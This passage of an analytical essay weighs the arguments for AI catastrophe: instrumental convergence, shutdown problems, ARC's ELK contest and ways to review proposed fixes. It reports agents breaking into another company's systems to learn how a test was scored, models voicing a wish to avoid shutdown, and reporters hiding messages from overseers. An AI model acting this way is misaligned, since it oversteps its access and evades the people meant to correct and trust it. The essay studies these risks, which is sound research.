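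GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what the model knows, which the last section distinguished from how it acts. The point about broad training is stronger, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their methods worked on tests the inventors hadn't seen. But the green tea machine is a favorable example, because it has every human value and only one is a little too strong. A machine that lacked one value entirely could do much more damage, for the reason Russell gave about variables missing from an objective.

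### Does a trained system have a goal?

The paperclip maker wants the same thing every day. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the mistakes of real models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

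The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than a machine's pursuit of the wrong goal.

This is evidence against picturing every AI as a paperclip maker, but it has limits. If a larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, the share from variance can rise because bias fell faster. A wrong answer to a science question also isn't a goal, and a machine with a steady goal might try a different method each time. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found a trend in the other direction for preferences. When models chose between pairs of outcomes, the larger models' choices fitted a single utility function better.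 But those were stated choices, and a model may not act on them.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test in July. The agents seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored. That behavior is too purposeful to attribute to random error, but its apparent goal is much closer to what training rewards than making paperclips would be.

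### Goals drawn at random

Premise 3 is that most final goals make resources and survival useful. Gallow tests a version of this with Sia, the superintelligent agent from the earlier milk example, but this time nobody knows what Sia wants. The world could turn out in finitely many ways, and Gallow gives each a random number for how much Sia would like it. The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one outcome reveals nothing about the rest. They have the same average and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

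Suppose Sia can either seize a power station or leave it alone. Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either option, and that the same holds for any two options. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image. If Sia likes something more than average in one, it likes it less than average by the same amount in the other, so its preference between the two options is reversed.

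With three or more options, some are more likely to come out on top. If the numbers also follow the same bell curve, the spread of values that option *A* might have for Sia is proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that *A* leads to outcome *W*. This is 1 for an option with a certain result, about 0.71 for one that depends on a coin toss, and about 0.41 for one that depends on the roll of a die. An option with many possible results is worth an average of many random numbers, so it is seldom the best or the worst. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances for three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

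The second bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia must take one of ten prizes and sees one each day. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it waits on the first day. This bias differs from a bias towards survival. Gallow describes another game, in which Sia can take a safe option, which leaves it no further choices, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A Sia that commits to a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

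Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either choose between two prizes with the desires it has, or change its desires so that it would take the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this kind of result, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't necessarily fail to do what that goal required. A natural reply is that the agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to change it.

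Gallow's model, then, clearly supports only one of Bostrom's five means, keeping one's goals. Gallow also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say 500,000,000. In the model, each of *n* options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance. That is 25% for three options, which would be alarming if one were a catastrophe, but practically nothing for a realistic list of thousands.

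### A million steps

A reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that the result shows at most that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, while the argument is about how most of the *best* plans begin. The reader imagined a world with a million time steps, in which Sia can either make small changes from the start or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. The reader argued that, for most goals, the best plan would start with improving the technology.

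A smaller example shows how both claims can be true. A robot can move up to one metre along a straight track in each of ten steps. If it spends the first step fitting a better motor, it can move up to ten metres in each of the other nine. Its goal is to finish at a metre mark picked at random from the 90 on each side of the start. Any two marks are equally likely to be the goal, just as any two plans are equally likely in Gallow's result. But without the motor, the robot can reach only 20 of the 180 marks, so for eight goals out of nine it has to fit the motor first.

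Gallow replied that two of the biases work in opposite directions in the reader's world. More plans may start with better technology, but their results may be harder to predict, and Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader then removed both effects by making the world fully predictable and giving Sia the same number of actions either way.

Under Gallow's own assumptions, that change also removes the advantage of better technology. If Sia's liking for each complete history of the world is an independent random number, each history is equally likely to be its favourite, and each first step leads to equally many histories. The robot needs the motor because it cares only about where it finishes, and so values all routes to the same mark equally.

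The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent values similar histories similarly. Other readers of the draft thought it would, and they seem right. A machine that wants paperclips will hardly care whether a history contains one extra speck of dust. Gallow's proof is sound for goals with no pattern, but the goals people worry about do have patterns. One of these readers also rejected the use of random goals altogether, because the goals that matter are the ones that real training methods produce. This objection applies equally to the million-step reply.

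### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main objection to Premise 3 would apply even if power were useful for every goal. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too, such as fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad therefore separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve its goals.
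- The agent will probably pursue power.
- It will probably pursue enough power to leave humanity permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The argument needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first.

Some of these arguments rely on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. Roughly, if one shuffles the rewards among the states of a simple environment, the choice that leads to more states is best in at least as many arrangements as the choice that leads to fewer. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so it usually isn't the best choice. For example, if an agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is "off", and the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of them, the agent prefers "off" only one time in four.

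In reply, Thorstad replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If 97 of the 100 states are in Dreamland, the same reasoning implies that the agent will choose Dreamland 97% of the time. Either people could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion, which also weakens the example of the robot on the track, because that example treats every mark as an equally likely goal.

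Tarsney defends convergence without counting in this way. Suppose an agent in situation A could do everything it could do in situation B, and more. It can never expect to do worse in A, and for some goals it will do better, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose A. If A extends its abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A and will accept a small risk to get there. Survival often has this kind of advantage, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

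But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices without information about the agent's goals. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about anything would give up nothing by taking that power. So Premise 3 is most convincing for a machine that already satisfies Premise 4.

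Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, accept that some arguments for convergence may fail if people know nothing about a machine's goals. They suggest assuming more about its circumstances instead. A machine has more reason to want power if its owners keep destroying and replacing AI systems and frustrating their goals than if its owners treat it well. This repair is reasonable, but it makes the danger depend partly on how people behave, so they could reduce it by behaving differently.

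Thorstad's bank example is also limited, because Thorstad leaves the bank alone out of other values that, according to Premise 2, the machine may lack. If Thorstad is right that training will probably give machines most of those values, Premise 3 is much weaker.

### Would a paperclip maker trust its helpers?

Premise 4 is that people won't be able to stop the machine. The economist Joshua Gans accepts that a powerful enough machine would win, but questions whether a paperclip maker would let itself become that powerful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts with an economy in which the strong take what they want from the weak, and the paperclip maker begins with no strength. If strength always brings in more resources than the machine spends on it, and the machine can buy it directly, the machine keeps buying until it can take everything.

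Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. The paperclip maker now has the same problem as the people who built it. A power-seeking helper would have a different goal, want more resources than the paperclip maker has, and be stronger. It would take everything and leave nothing for paperclips, so the paperclip maker never switches it on. The paperclip maker will still switch on research helpers, because it can withhold resources from them. Since it can't seize what it needs, it has to trade, and people end up no worse off.

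Gans published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. Its conclusion depends heavily on the machine being nearly certain to lose control. Suppose the machine can make 1,000 clips by trading. If it switches on a helper instead, it gets a billion clips if the helper stays obedient and none if the helper takes over. Switching the helper on makes more clips on average if the chance of obedience is above one in a million, so a machine that only counts clips would accept a risk that a cautious person would find absurd.

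Gans recognises that a machine might be better than people at controlling its helpers. The machine could tell a helper to gather resources and hand them over, but Gans answers that the helper could never be sure it had gathered enough, the same difficulty that makes Bostrom's machine count its paperclips forever. This is a fair answer if the helper maximises without limit. But a paperclip maker's goal is much easier to write down than human values, so the machine could give the helper an exact copy. It might also run faster on more computers, without creating a helper with a different goal. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter version for general readers, Gans concedes that the argument fails if machines can "just do it", and thinks the greater risk may be a person who builds an AI to seek power in the first place.

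Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a related argument that depends on the order in which machines gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of a more capable AI with different goals, and aligning that AI. A machine that can improve itself and recognise the danger, but can't yet align the more capable AI, has a reason to hold back. A machine that can only improve itself may go ahead without noticing the danger, and one with all three abilities can improve itself safely. Salib argues that the safer orders are much more likely.

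These arguments are most useful against a story in which one machine secretly makes itself much stronger. They are less reassuring if companies keep building stronger machines, whether or not the existing machines would have chosen to build them.

### How much would be left for people?

Even a machine that could take everything might not do so. In Gans's first model, the machine takes all the resources only if it still has a use for the last of them. A critic of Cappelen and colleagues compares AI systems to countries, which seek power but don't usually destroy every rival, partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries also deter one another, and that people may be unable to deter a machine far stronger than they are.

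The point that a machine might care a little about people is harder to dismiss. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. A machine that had the rest, and cared about people even slightly, could leave them the Earth while setting back its other goals very little. Premise 5, that a world serving the machine's goal will contain little that people value, is therefore most secure if the machine doesn't care about people at all.

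Defenders can answer that it matters what the machine cares about, since the nanny in Loosemore's example values people's pleasure and puts them all on a drip. Tarsney also mentions the danger that, whatever the final result, the machine might kill or enslave people while gaining power because they could get in its way.

### Can anyone test the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate human work, made a more general complaint in their 2025 essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They mainly criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. They objected that the book's case rests more on stories and analogies than on evidence, and that it fits whatever today's models do. They argued that bad behavior counts as support for the theory, while good behavior can be explained by saying that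 the model is too weak to misbehave or is hiding its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some outcomes are easier to predict than the way they come about. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They also think the most important test comes too late, because developers can study a machine only before it is strong enough to take over. The behaviour that matters comes afterwards, and a failure then would leave nobody to learn from it.

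The ice cube is a weak comparison because people know from experience that ice melts, and they have no experience with superintelligence. The point about timing is better, since a machine that can't win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Reviewers of the book, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier, objected that this makes the argument depend on a sudden jump in ability. If machines improve gradually, developers may see many partial failures and learn from them before any machine can win.

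Probability theory also requires that if bad behaviour in a test would support the argument, good behaviour must count against it. Suppose someone gives the argument even odds, and expects bad behaviour with a probability of 50% if the argument is right and 25% if it is wrong. Bad behaviour should then raise their confidence to about 67%, and good behaviour should lower it to 40%. Defenders can expect good behaviour from weak models and so treat it as only slight evidence against the argument. But they can't count every failure in their favour and give no weight to successes, and critics can't do the reverse.

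Critics also charge that the argument changes whenever somebody answers it. They say that stories about careless orders gave way to stories about squiggles, and that when language models turned out to understand people, defenders began asking whether the models cared. The record only partly supports this charge. Yudkowsky's 2003 paperclip message contains no order, and the first two statements on the list Caplan published in 2016 are still Premises 1 and 3. But defenders have let popular versions stand for years before disowning them, so it is fair to ask them to state in advance what would change their minds.

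Researchers can already test parts of the argument, such as whether larger models pursue goals more consistently, whether good training carries over to new situations, and whether models resist shutdown when something important is at stake. They can't yet test a machine that could take over, so predictions about how it would behave, good or bad, are untested.

### Faults in the teaching and faults in the argument

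Some of these criticisms apply only to the parables, and a teacher could address them all by telling a different story. A story about a careless order makes better instructions look like the solution. A machine that pursues one goal with perfect consistency is easy to describe but unlike most systems that people have built, and Hägele and colleagues' results are a good reason to stop presenting it as typical. A story also has only one ending, so it can make a possible outcome seem certain.

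Other criticisms apply to the argument itself, not just to the paperclip story. Thorstad asks for evidence that machines will get their goals badly wrong, not just slightly wrong. This challenges Premise 2, and nobody has fully provided that evidence. Premise 3 has a real weakness, because a machine could find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Gans offers a narrower challenge to Premise 4, and a machine that cared about people a little would be a problem for Premise 5.

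None of these objections refutes the argument, but together they affect how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Suppose someone is sure of Premise 1 and gives each of the other four a probability of 80%, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

This person thinks each premise is probably true but should not conclude that disaster is probable. A 41% chance of disaster would still be a good reason to worry.

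## How can a reviewer tell whether a fix meets the difficulty?

To judge a fix, a reviewer has to separate the argument from the story that conveys it. Philosophers must do the same with thought experiments, which are imaginary cases meant to support a conclusion, and their methods also work on alignment parables.

### Wooden buckets and leather buckets

Norton (2004) argues in *On Thought Experiments* that thought experiments in science are "merely picturesque argumentation". A story about falling bodies or spinning buckets starts from assumptions, some unstated, and reaches its result by ordinary reasoning. Norton has not yet found a scientific thought experiment that can't be rewritten as an explicit argument. The IEET rewrote the paperclip maker story in this way.

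One of Norton's examples is Isaac Newton's bucket. When a bucket of water spins, the water's surface curves, and stays curved even when the water and the bucket are turning together. Newton took this as evidence that the water was rotating relative to space itself. Norton remarks that it makes no difference whether the bucket is wooden or leather. A good thought experiment has a structure that supports the conclusion, plus other details the teller can change freely.

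It isn't always obvious which details belong to the structure. Norton describes a rod cut from a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it left behind. The rod flies towards the slot at an angle. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction they are moving. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and passes through. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod seems too long to fit. The mistake is assuming that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view, which looks like an incidental detail. If they are parallel as seen from the plate, they are tilted relative to each other as seen from the rod, and the tilt lets the rod through. A reader who overlooks this might wrongly conclude that moving objects don't really shrink.

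Not all philosophers accept Norton's account. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments can do more than arguments based on observation. Norton answers that people can tell good thought experiments from bad ones only by checking their assumptions. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that a good logical form is not enough to justify a thought experiment. Reviewers of alignment fixes don't need to settle this dispute, because writers use the parables to support claims about real machines, and those claims need reasons that other people can check.

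The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such stories "intuition pumps" and advised readers to vary each detail and see what changes. If the paperclip maker makes stamps instead, the danger is the same. If it is no more capable than a stapler, the danger disappears, so its capability matters. The danger also disappears if its final goal is to do what people want. If it has a hundred equally capable rivals, the result is unclear, which suggests that the argument depends on whether it has such rivals, a detail most tellings leave out.

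The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2009 about people who use a detail to avoid a question. In his example, a doctor has ten patients who need transplants, and a healthy traveller has the organs that would save them. When Alexander asked someone whether the doctor should kill the traveller, the person replied that the patients' bodies would reject the organs. Alexander then asked for an answer in the "least convenient possible world", where the traveller is compatible with all ten. One reader suggested that the patients draw lots, so that one would die and the other nine would get the organs. In a less convenient world, only the traveller's organs match. People could keep finding ways around the question and ruling them out without ever discussing whether it is right to kill one person to save ten.

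A detail of the story matters only if a premise of the argument depends on it. In the coffee robot story, the robot's certainty about what people want matters to the argument, but the position of its off switch doesn't.

One of Alexander's readers worried that constant practice with inconvenient worlds would train people to stop looking for creative solutions to real problems. The complaint is fair if someone uses the method to reject a useful precaution, such as moving the robot's switch out of reach.

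### A contest with counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, ran a contest that worked much like this. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives the rules. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answers.

In ARC's example, an AI helps to guard a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The AI may be able to tell that the diamond has gone, while people watching the video think it is safe. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about what really happened. The reporter might instead learn to predict what people would believe from the video.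 Both kinds of reporter give the same answers when people can see the truth, so both do equally well in training.

Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC tried to describe a situation in which each method would produce the wrong kind of reporter. An entry didn't have to solve the whole problem, but it had to handle all the counterexamples ARC had already published or explain why they were impossible. It earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it, and could earn up to $50,000.

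ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the opening round and split $70,000 among eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody solved the problem. Most entries used approaches ARC had already considered, and about 90% of them fell into a small number of families.

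| Proposed training rule | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state | A dishonest reporter can make its invented answers vary at random |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter can hide useful information in the wording of false answers |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the AI's state barely changes | A small change in the state, such as adding the word "not", can mean a large change in the world, so honest answers may jump too |
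| Let the reporter use only a few parts of the AI's state | Predicting what people will believe may take fewer parts than finding the truth |
| Train several reporters and require them to agree | They can all agree on what people would believe |

Each of these rules rewards a feature that its inventor expected honest answers to have, but dishonest answers can have just as much of it, or more. One of Arbital's readers compared this with mathematical research, where several promising approaches often fail because of the same problem. Once researchers understand that problem, they can try to solve it instead of trying yet another approach.

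The contest also gave credit for partial progress. Some entrants proposed limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers, to stop it from hiding messages in the wording. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide messages in its choice of claims about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC awarded prizes to those entries because this counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption.

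ARC's counterexamples describe the worst case, in which the AI's picture of the world can be arbitrarily larger and more complicated than a person's. ARC acknowledged that such situations might never arise in practice, so an entry that failed lacked a guarantee but might have worked on a real system. One reader objected that a method that must work for every possible AI can't use the structure of any particular one, and that this rules out the most promising approaches. ARC's Mark Xu still put the chance of solving the worst case at perhaps one in three.

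### Which rule does the fix give up?

A later contest, AI Alignment Awards, offered up to $100,000 for progress on the shutdown problem from *Corrigibility* and on a second problem, AI systems that learn the wrong goal. It received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes, ranging from $5,000 to $16,000.

Thornley won the largest prize for an early version of the shutdown theorems and the idea of a machine with no preference about how long it runs. Soares, one of the judges, praised Thornley for dividing the problem into smaller assumptions and arguing about which of them designers could weaken. Soares thought the entry should have been more concise and said more about the consequences of weakening those assumptions.

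Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no machine with consistent preferences can follow both of these rules:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions give the same chance of shutdown, prefer the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action is better than another when a shutdown happens, and also better when it doesn't, prefer that action.

Under weak indifference, a machine never gives up utility just to change the chance of a shutdown. An example with four actions shows how the rules conflict. Suppose the machine's utility is the number of coins it collects.

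| Action | Chance of shutdown | Coins if it shuts down | Coins if it keeps running | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

A and B have the same chance of shutdown, so sane pure bets makes the machine prefer A to B. B gives one more coin than C whether or not the machine shuts down, so weak indifference makes it prefer B to C. Sane pure bets makes it prefer C to D. D gives one more coin than A in either case, so weak indifference makes it prefer D to A. Its preferences form a cycle, so it has no best option.

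Snyder showed that similar cases exist for any nontrivial utility function. A fix for the shutdown problem must therefore break at least one of the rules, and a reviewer can ask which one it breaks and how serious the consequences are. An ordinary maximiser prefers A to D because A makes a shutdown less likely, so it breaks weak indifference. The indifferent machine from *Corrigibility* counts only the coins it expects if nobody shuts it down, so it prefers D to C and gives up seven expected coins, which breaks sane pure bets. Soares thought the result would be useful for analysing proposals in this way.

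Ethan Perez and colleagues won a prize in the shutdown contest without proposing a fix. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Tests like these could reveal flaws in fixes that other people propose.

A fix can also meet a contest's target when the target is slightly wrong. Ryan Carey, who had studied quantilizers, argued in a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) that corrigibility isn't quite what a guarantee of safety requires. He proposed a different standard that starts with obeying an instruction to shut down.

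### Soares and the "hard bits"

In 2022 Soares reviewed more than a dozen research plans in the post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard bit that concerned him most was the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't keep up. He compared this to people, who evolved to reproduce and then invented birth control.

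Soares asked whether each plan would help with this problem if it achieved everything its supporters hoped for. By his count, at least nine plans assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, and about two more might contribute slightly to safety. Only four or five tried to solve part of it. One was John Wentworth's search for concepts that any intelligent system would find useful, which Soares counted as a real attempt even though he thought Wentworth's main hypothesis was wrong.

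He was more critical of a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful. He argued that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable machine pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds. Truthfulness is harder to define than a diamond, since it depends on what people will understand from the machine's words. The proposal therefore substituted a harder goal without solving the problem of how to keep a machine pursuing it.

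The alignment appendix's main author replied that the truthfulness paper had never offered truthfulness as a solution to alignment. The appendix had warned that work on truthfulness would meet many of the same difficulties. Soares had thus criticised the paper for not solving a problem it wasn't meant to solve. He had warned readers that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans, and he hadn't checked his descriptions with most of the people concerned.

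Christiano objected that the sharp left turn was too vague to judge plans by. Soares had argued that a reporter like the one in ARC's contest might no longer interpret an AI correctly once the AI gained new abilities by some means other than its original training. Christiano listed four such means, including searching for strategies internally and designing new algorithms, and didn't think any of them was fatal to ARC's approach. He wanted someone to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed.

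Wentworth answered that stating a problem precisely can be the hardest part of solving it. He thought reviewers who keep seeing similar failures should be free to reject plans that ignore the pattern, even before anyone can define it. Christiano said that he might agree if people had found many plans that failed because of a sharp left turn, but that the existing plans failed for simpler reasons. Wentworth largely accepted this.

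Others doubted that a sharp left turn would happen. Rohin Shah thought it unlikely and preferred to work on the situations he expected, while Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%. Quintin Pope argued that how people acquire values during their lives is a much better guide to AI training than evolution is. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later awarded $50,000 to Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

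Soares's question is useful even to people who reject his view of the problem, because it separates what a plan is meant to do from how likely it is to succeed. But reviewers shouldn't treat the answer as a judgment of the whole plan. For someone who gives a sharp left turn a 20% chance, a plan that doesn't address it could still work in the other 80% of cases.

### Seven questions

The methods of the philosophers and the contests suggest seven questions for anyone reviewing a fix.

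1. **Does it still work if the story has another goal?** The reviewer can retell the story with a machine that wants to cure a disease or count grains of sand. If the fix depends on some fact about paperclips, it probably doesn't answer the argument.
2. **Which premise does it deny?** If its proposer can't identify either a false premise or a faulty step in the argument, the fix is probably story-level.
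3. **Does it hold for a more capable machine?** Yudkowsky has complained that people imagine a powerful machine when a critic calls their plan useless and a weak one when a critic calls it dangerous. The reviewer should ask what job the machine is for, and then assume the same level of ability throughout.
4. **Does it cover any helpers the machine builds?** A limit on the machine's own actions may not apply to another program that it starts.
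5. **Does an ordinary word hide the original problem?** "Stop when you have finished, and do no harm" sounds complete, but a designer still has to define "finished" and "harm". Defining "harm" might require most of the human values that the fix was supposed to make unnecessary.
6. **How would training produce the property?** The proposer should say what developers would reward, and what else a machine could learn that would earn the same reward.
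7. **What result would count against it?** The proposer should answer this before anyone runs the test, so that nobody can explain away a bad result later.

The table applies these questions to five of the fixes. The capped machine has no penalty for effort, and "deference" means Russell's proposal for a machine that serves people but is unsure what they want.

| Question | Plain cap | Cap with a time limit | Stop button | Deference under uncertainty | Quantilizer |
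|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another goal? | No better; any capped goal leaves something to check | Only if the job is short | Almost any unfinished job gives a reason to guard the button | Yes, if the machine does the job in order to serve people | Yes, if data exist on how people do the new job |
| Premise denied? | None | Part of 3, mainly after the deadline | Aims at 4, but 3 undermines it | 2, and the part of 3 about shutdown while people know more | None, but the machine rarely picks extreme plans |
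| More capable machine? | Finds more ways to check | Can do more before the deadline | Has more ways to prevent a press | May learn what people know without deferring | The bound still holds, but harder jobs weaken it |
| Helpers? | Not covered | May keep running after the deadline | Covered only if they obey the button too | May lose their reason to defer as well | May not be quantilizers |
| Hidden problem? | "Exactly a million": how certain must it be? | "Done": who cleans up? | "Off": what must stop? | "What people want" | "Ordinary" behaviour: is it safe? |
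| Training? | May learn to repeat capped runs | May learn to start a new job after each deadline | May learn to stop only when little is at stake | No reliable method known | Trained system may not choose plans this way |
| Evidence against? | Gathers equipment after reaching the number | Seizes resources early or leaves helpers running | Avoids a stop that would ruin its job | Overrides a person who is right | Does more than 1/*q* times the average harm of ordinary behaviour |

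Some of the answers matter more than others. A plain cap fails mainly because it denies no premise, and a better training method wouldn't change that. Deference does deny a premise, so research on how to train it could help. The prediction about the quantilizer is the most precise, but it could be difficult to test. If ordinary people cause a catastrophe one time in a billion, no practical number of trials would show whether the machine stays within ten times that rate.

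The stop button does badly on most of the questions, but many of the bad answers apply only if the machine can interfere with the button or build helpers. If developers have good evidence that their system can do neither, they can rely on the button for now and repeat the review before making the system more capable.

### Where reviews go wrong

A critic who assumes the machine has unlimited ability can reject any fix. If the designers lock the machine in a room, the critic can say it would persuade a guard to open the door. If there are no guards, the critic can say it would discover new physics and escape. Such a critic would reject good fixes as well as bad ones, so a reviewer learns nothing from the rejection. Critics should therefore say which ability a failure requires. Developers can test the claim that "it could copy itself to another computer", but not the claim that "it would think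 of something". ARC handled this fairly well in its contest by publishing its assumptions and letting entrants challenge them.

Reviewers also disagree about how hard the problem is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is positive about the alignment of current models, but uses a difficulty scale from the AI researcher Chris Olah to explain why the future is still worrying. Its author would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect. A reviewer who expects a problem that easy could reasonably accept a fix because it passes good tests, such as the held-out benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. One who expects a harder problem will ask about failures that the tests can't detect. The two may agree on every fact about the fix and still judge it differently, so each should say how hard they expect the problem to be.

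The choice of reviewers can influence the result too. One critic complained that the AI Alignment Awards panel had no senior machine-learning researchers. The organisers said they would prefer a diverse panel and precise marking criteria, other things being equal, but that many of the core problems were not yet defined well enough for precise criteria.

A hurried review can hurt newcomers with sound ideas the most. One winner in ARC's contest, who had been on the LessWrong forum for about a month, disputed one of ARC's counterexamples in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Another entrant argued that ARC had answered a different proposal from the one submitted. An ARC researcher admitted misremembering the entry and possibly misunderstanding it, and asked for a more precise description. ARC also said that its judging involved "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards,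 and that it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

Even a good reviewer will reject some sound proposals. Suppose 10 of 200 proposals are sound, and a reviewer accepts 70% of the sound ones and rejects 90% of the unsound ones. The reviewer accepts 7 sound proposals and 19 unsound ones, and rejects 3 sound ones. A second reader could recover some of those 3, but would have to go through all 174 rejections to find them.

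Reviewers can also receive more proposals than they have time to read. Suppose a website where researchers post papers limited each submitter to two a month. The total could still rise if more people submitted, and the limit would delay a newcomer with three good papers as well as someone with thirty thin ones.

AI can add to reviewers' work by proposing fixes quickly, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with their 1,601 attempts. Automatic tests can sort many attempts when a benchmark exists, but they can't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. For ideas without a benchmark, ARC asked entrants either to describe a method precisely enough for someone to implement it, or to present a broad idea with a counterexample showing why that whole kind of solution fails. It also offered quick feedback on rough outlines, so people could learn early whether they had misunderstood the problem.
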